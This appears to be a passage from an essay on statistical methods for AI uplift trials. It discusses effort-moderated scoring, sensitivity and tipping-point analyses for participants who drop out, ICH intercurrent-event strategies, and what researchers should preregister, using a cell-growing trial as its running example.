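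Suppose a test has 20 easy questions, which people get right 80% of the time when they try, and 20 hard ones, which they get right 40% of the time. AI doesn't change these rates. Controls guess rapidly on half of the hard questions, and people with AI don't guess on any. If the rapid guesses are excluded from scoring, controls get 20 out of 30 right (67%) and people with AI get 24 out of 40 right (60%). AI seems to lower scores because the controls' remaining answers are mostly to easy questions.

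Item response theory corrects for this if researchers know how hard each question is. But a question that an AI system answers at once is easy for the AI arm and hard for controls, so it has no single difficulty. If researchers estimate difficulty separately for each arm, the scores aren't on the same scale unless something else links them.

Effort-moderated scoring is therefore safest on questions that both arms answer without AI, such as the last three problems in the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues. Researchers can use people outside the trial to estimate the difficulty of these questions and set the time thresholds. They still have to assume that people don't guess specifically on the questions they can't do. If losing the AI makes people click past problems they could have solved, dropping those guesses removes part of what the experiment was meant to measure, so the uncorrected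 scores belong in the paper too.

### How wrong an assumption would have to be

When people stop partway through a long task, nobody knows how they would have done if they had continued. A sensitivity analysis shows how much the result changes under different assumptions about them. For the cell-growing task in the Active Site trial, the table starts from the results for all participants and varies only the assumption about the 25 who missed too many sessions.

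| Assumption about the people who missed too many sessions | Without AI | With AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| They did as they actually did | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.6 points |
| They would have done as well as others in their arm | 62.5% | 79.7% | 17.2 points |
| All the controls would have succeeded, the others did as they did | 68.4% | 68.8% | 0.4 points |
| All those with AI would have succeeded, the controls did as they did | 55.3% | 83.1% | 27.9 points |

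The measured gain stays just above zero even if all 12 controls would have succeeded. Chance could explain all of these gains except perhaps the largest two. A reader who doubts the researchers' preferred assumption can look up the result under another.

Such an analysis should also cover people who came to every session and did nothing. If 10% of each arm had idled and failed, the true gap among people who tried would be about 19 points instead of 17.2. But if 14 of the 64 controls who met the attendance rule had idled and failed, and nobody in the AI arm had, the other 50 controls would have succeeded 80% of the time, and the gain would vanish. Analysts call this a tipping point, the value at which a conclusion changes. Readers can judge whether it is believable that 14 controls idled and nobody in the AI arm did.

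The evidence suggests that it isn't, but that evidence could be stronger. In the last week, controls rated their effort at 5.4 on average and the AI arm at 5.1. Participants gave these ratings each day for the tasks they reported working on, so someone who did nothing that day may have left no rating. Software on the study's laptops recorded active time, but Hong and colleagues used the records to report how long people spent on AI tools and websites, not to judge who was working. Publishing the number of idle hours in each arm would let readers check the tipping point directly.

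### What to decide before the trial

Drug regulators faced this problem long before the first uplift trial. In 2019, the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for testing medicines, published guidance on intercurrent events. These are events after assignment that affect what the result means, such as a patient stopping treatment. Under this guidance, researchers must state in advance how they will handle each kind of event. Hong and colleagues followed it and used what it calls a treatment policy strategy for their main result, counting people in their assigned arm even if they withdrew or broke the rules.

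The analysis of time to success used a hypothetical strategy, which estimates what would have happened if nobody had left. It assumes that people who left would have succeeded at the same rate as those who stayed. This is reasonable for someone who moved to another city but doubtful for someone who had lost interest. The finding that the AI arm grew cells about six days sooner depends partly on this assumption.

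The next table lists the questions a trial might ask, the analysis that answers each one, and what researchers should publish beforehand.

| Question | Analysis | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| What does offering AI do for these people, including whether they keep going? | Everyone as randomized | How to count people who leave |
| What does it do for people who have shown they will work? | Screening or a trial period, then everyone as randomized | The screening test and its cutoff |
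| What does AI do for people who use it when offered? | Complier effect | What counts as use, and how to detect it in controls |
| What does AI add for people who would keep trying anyway? | Bounds on the effect for persisters | What counts as staying, and whether AI could both keep people and drive them away |
| What would the gap be if everyone had tried? | Effort-moderated scoring for short questions, sensitivity analysis for long tasks | Time thresholds, and the range of assumptions to try |

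Without such a plan, researchers can look at several of these results and present the one they like best as the purpose of the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls this one of the most consequential freedoms researchers have. It recommends the intention-to-treat analysis as the main result and the complier effect as a check. Researchers should measure motivation and skill before assignment, report every exclusion with its reason, and run the analysis with and without the exclusions. During the trial, they should track how many people leave each arm and set a limit in advance that triggers a review, so they can find out why people are leaving in time to respond.

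Some of the guidelines' advice on effort could introduce the bias it is meant to prevent. They suggest reporting results with and without controlling for time spent. Suppose people with AI typically take one hour over a task and controls typically take three. Comparing only people who took three hours would set the AI arm's slowest members against typical controls, making AI look worse than it is. AI can also affect who fails attention checks during the task, even if the rule for excluding those people is preregistered. Comparing the results with and without the exclusions would reveal a conflict like the one in the opening example, where one analysis shows a gain of 8 points and the other a loss of 13, but it wouldn't show which result to believe.

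The guidelines also recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about AI, which would make trials much larger. The earlier example with 30% disengagement would need about 253 people in each arm instead of 149. Neither analysis of growing cells gives strong evidence at the stricter threshold, since the p-values were 0.059 and 0.025 in one-sided tests for improvement. According to the guidelines, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research, and they need expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses them to design studies or make policy.

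They also make a simple suggestion that needs no larger sample, which is to report results in a standard sentence that names the people, the task, the AI access, the comparison, the period and the size of the effect with its margin of error. For the Active Site trial, it might read: among 153 adults with little laboratory experience, eight weeks of access to mid-2025 AI models and the internet, compared with the internet alone, raised the share who succeeded at growing cells by 13.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 28.1). A claim about people who never give up would need to report bounds instead of a single figure and state the assumption about who stays.
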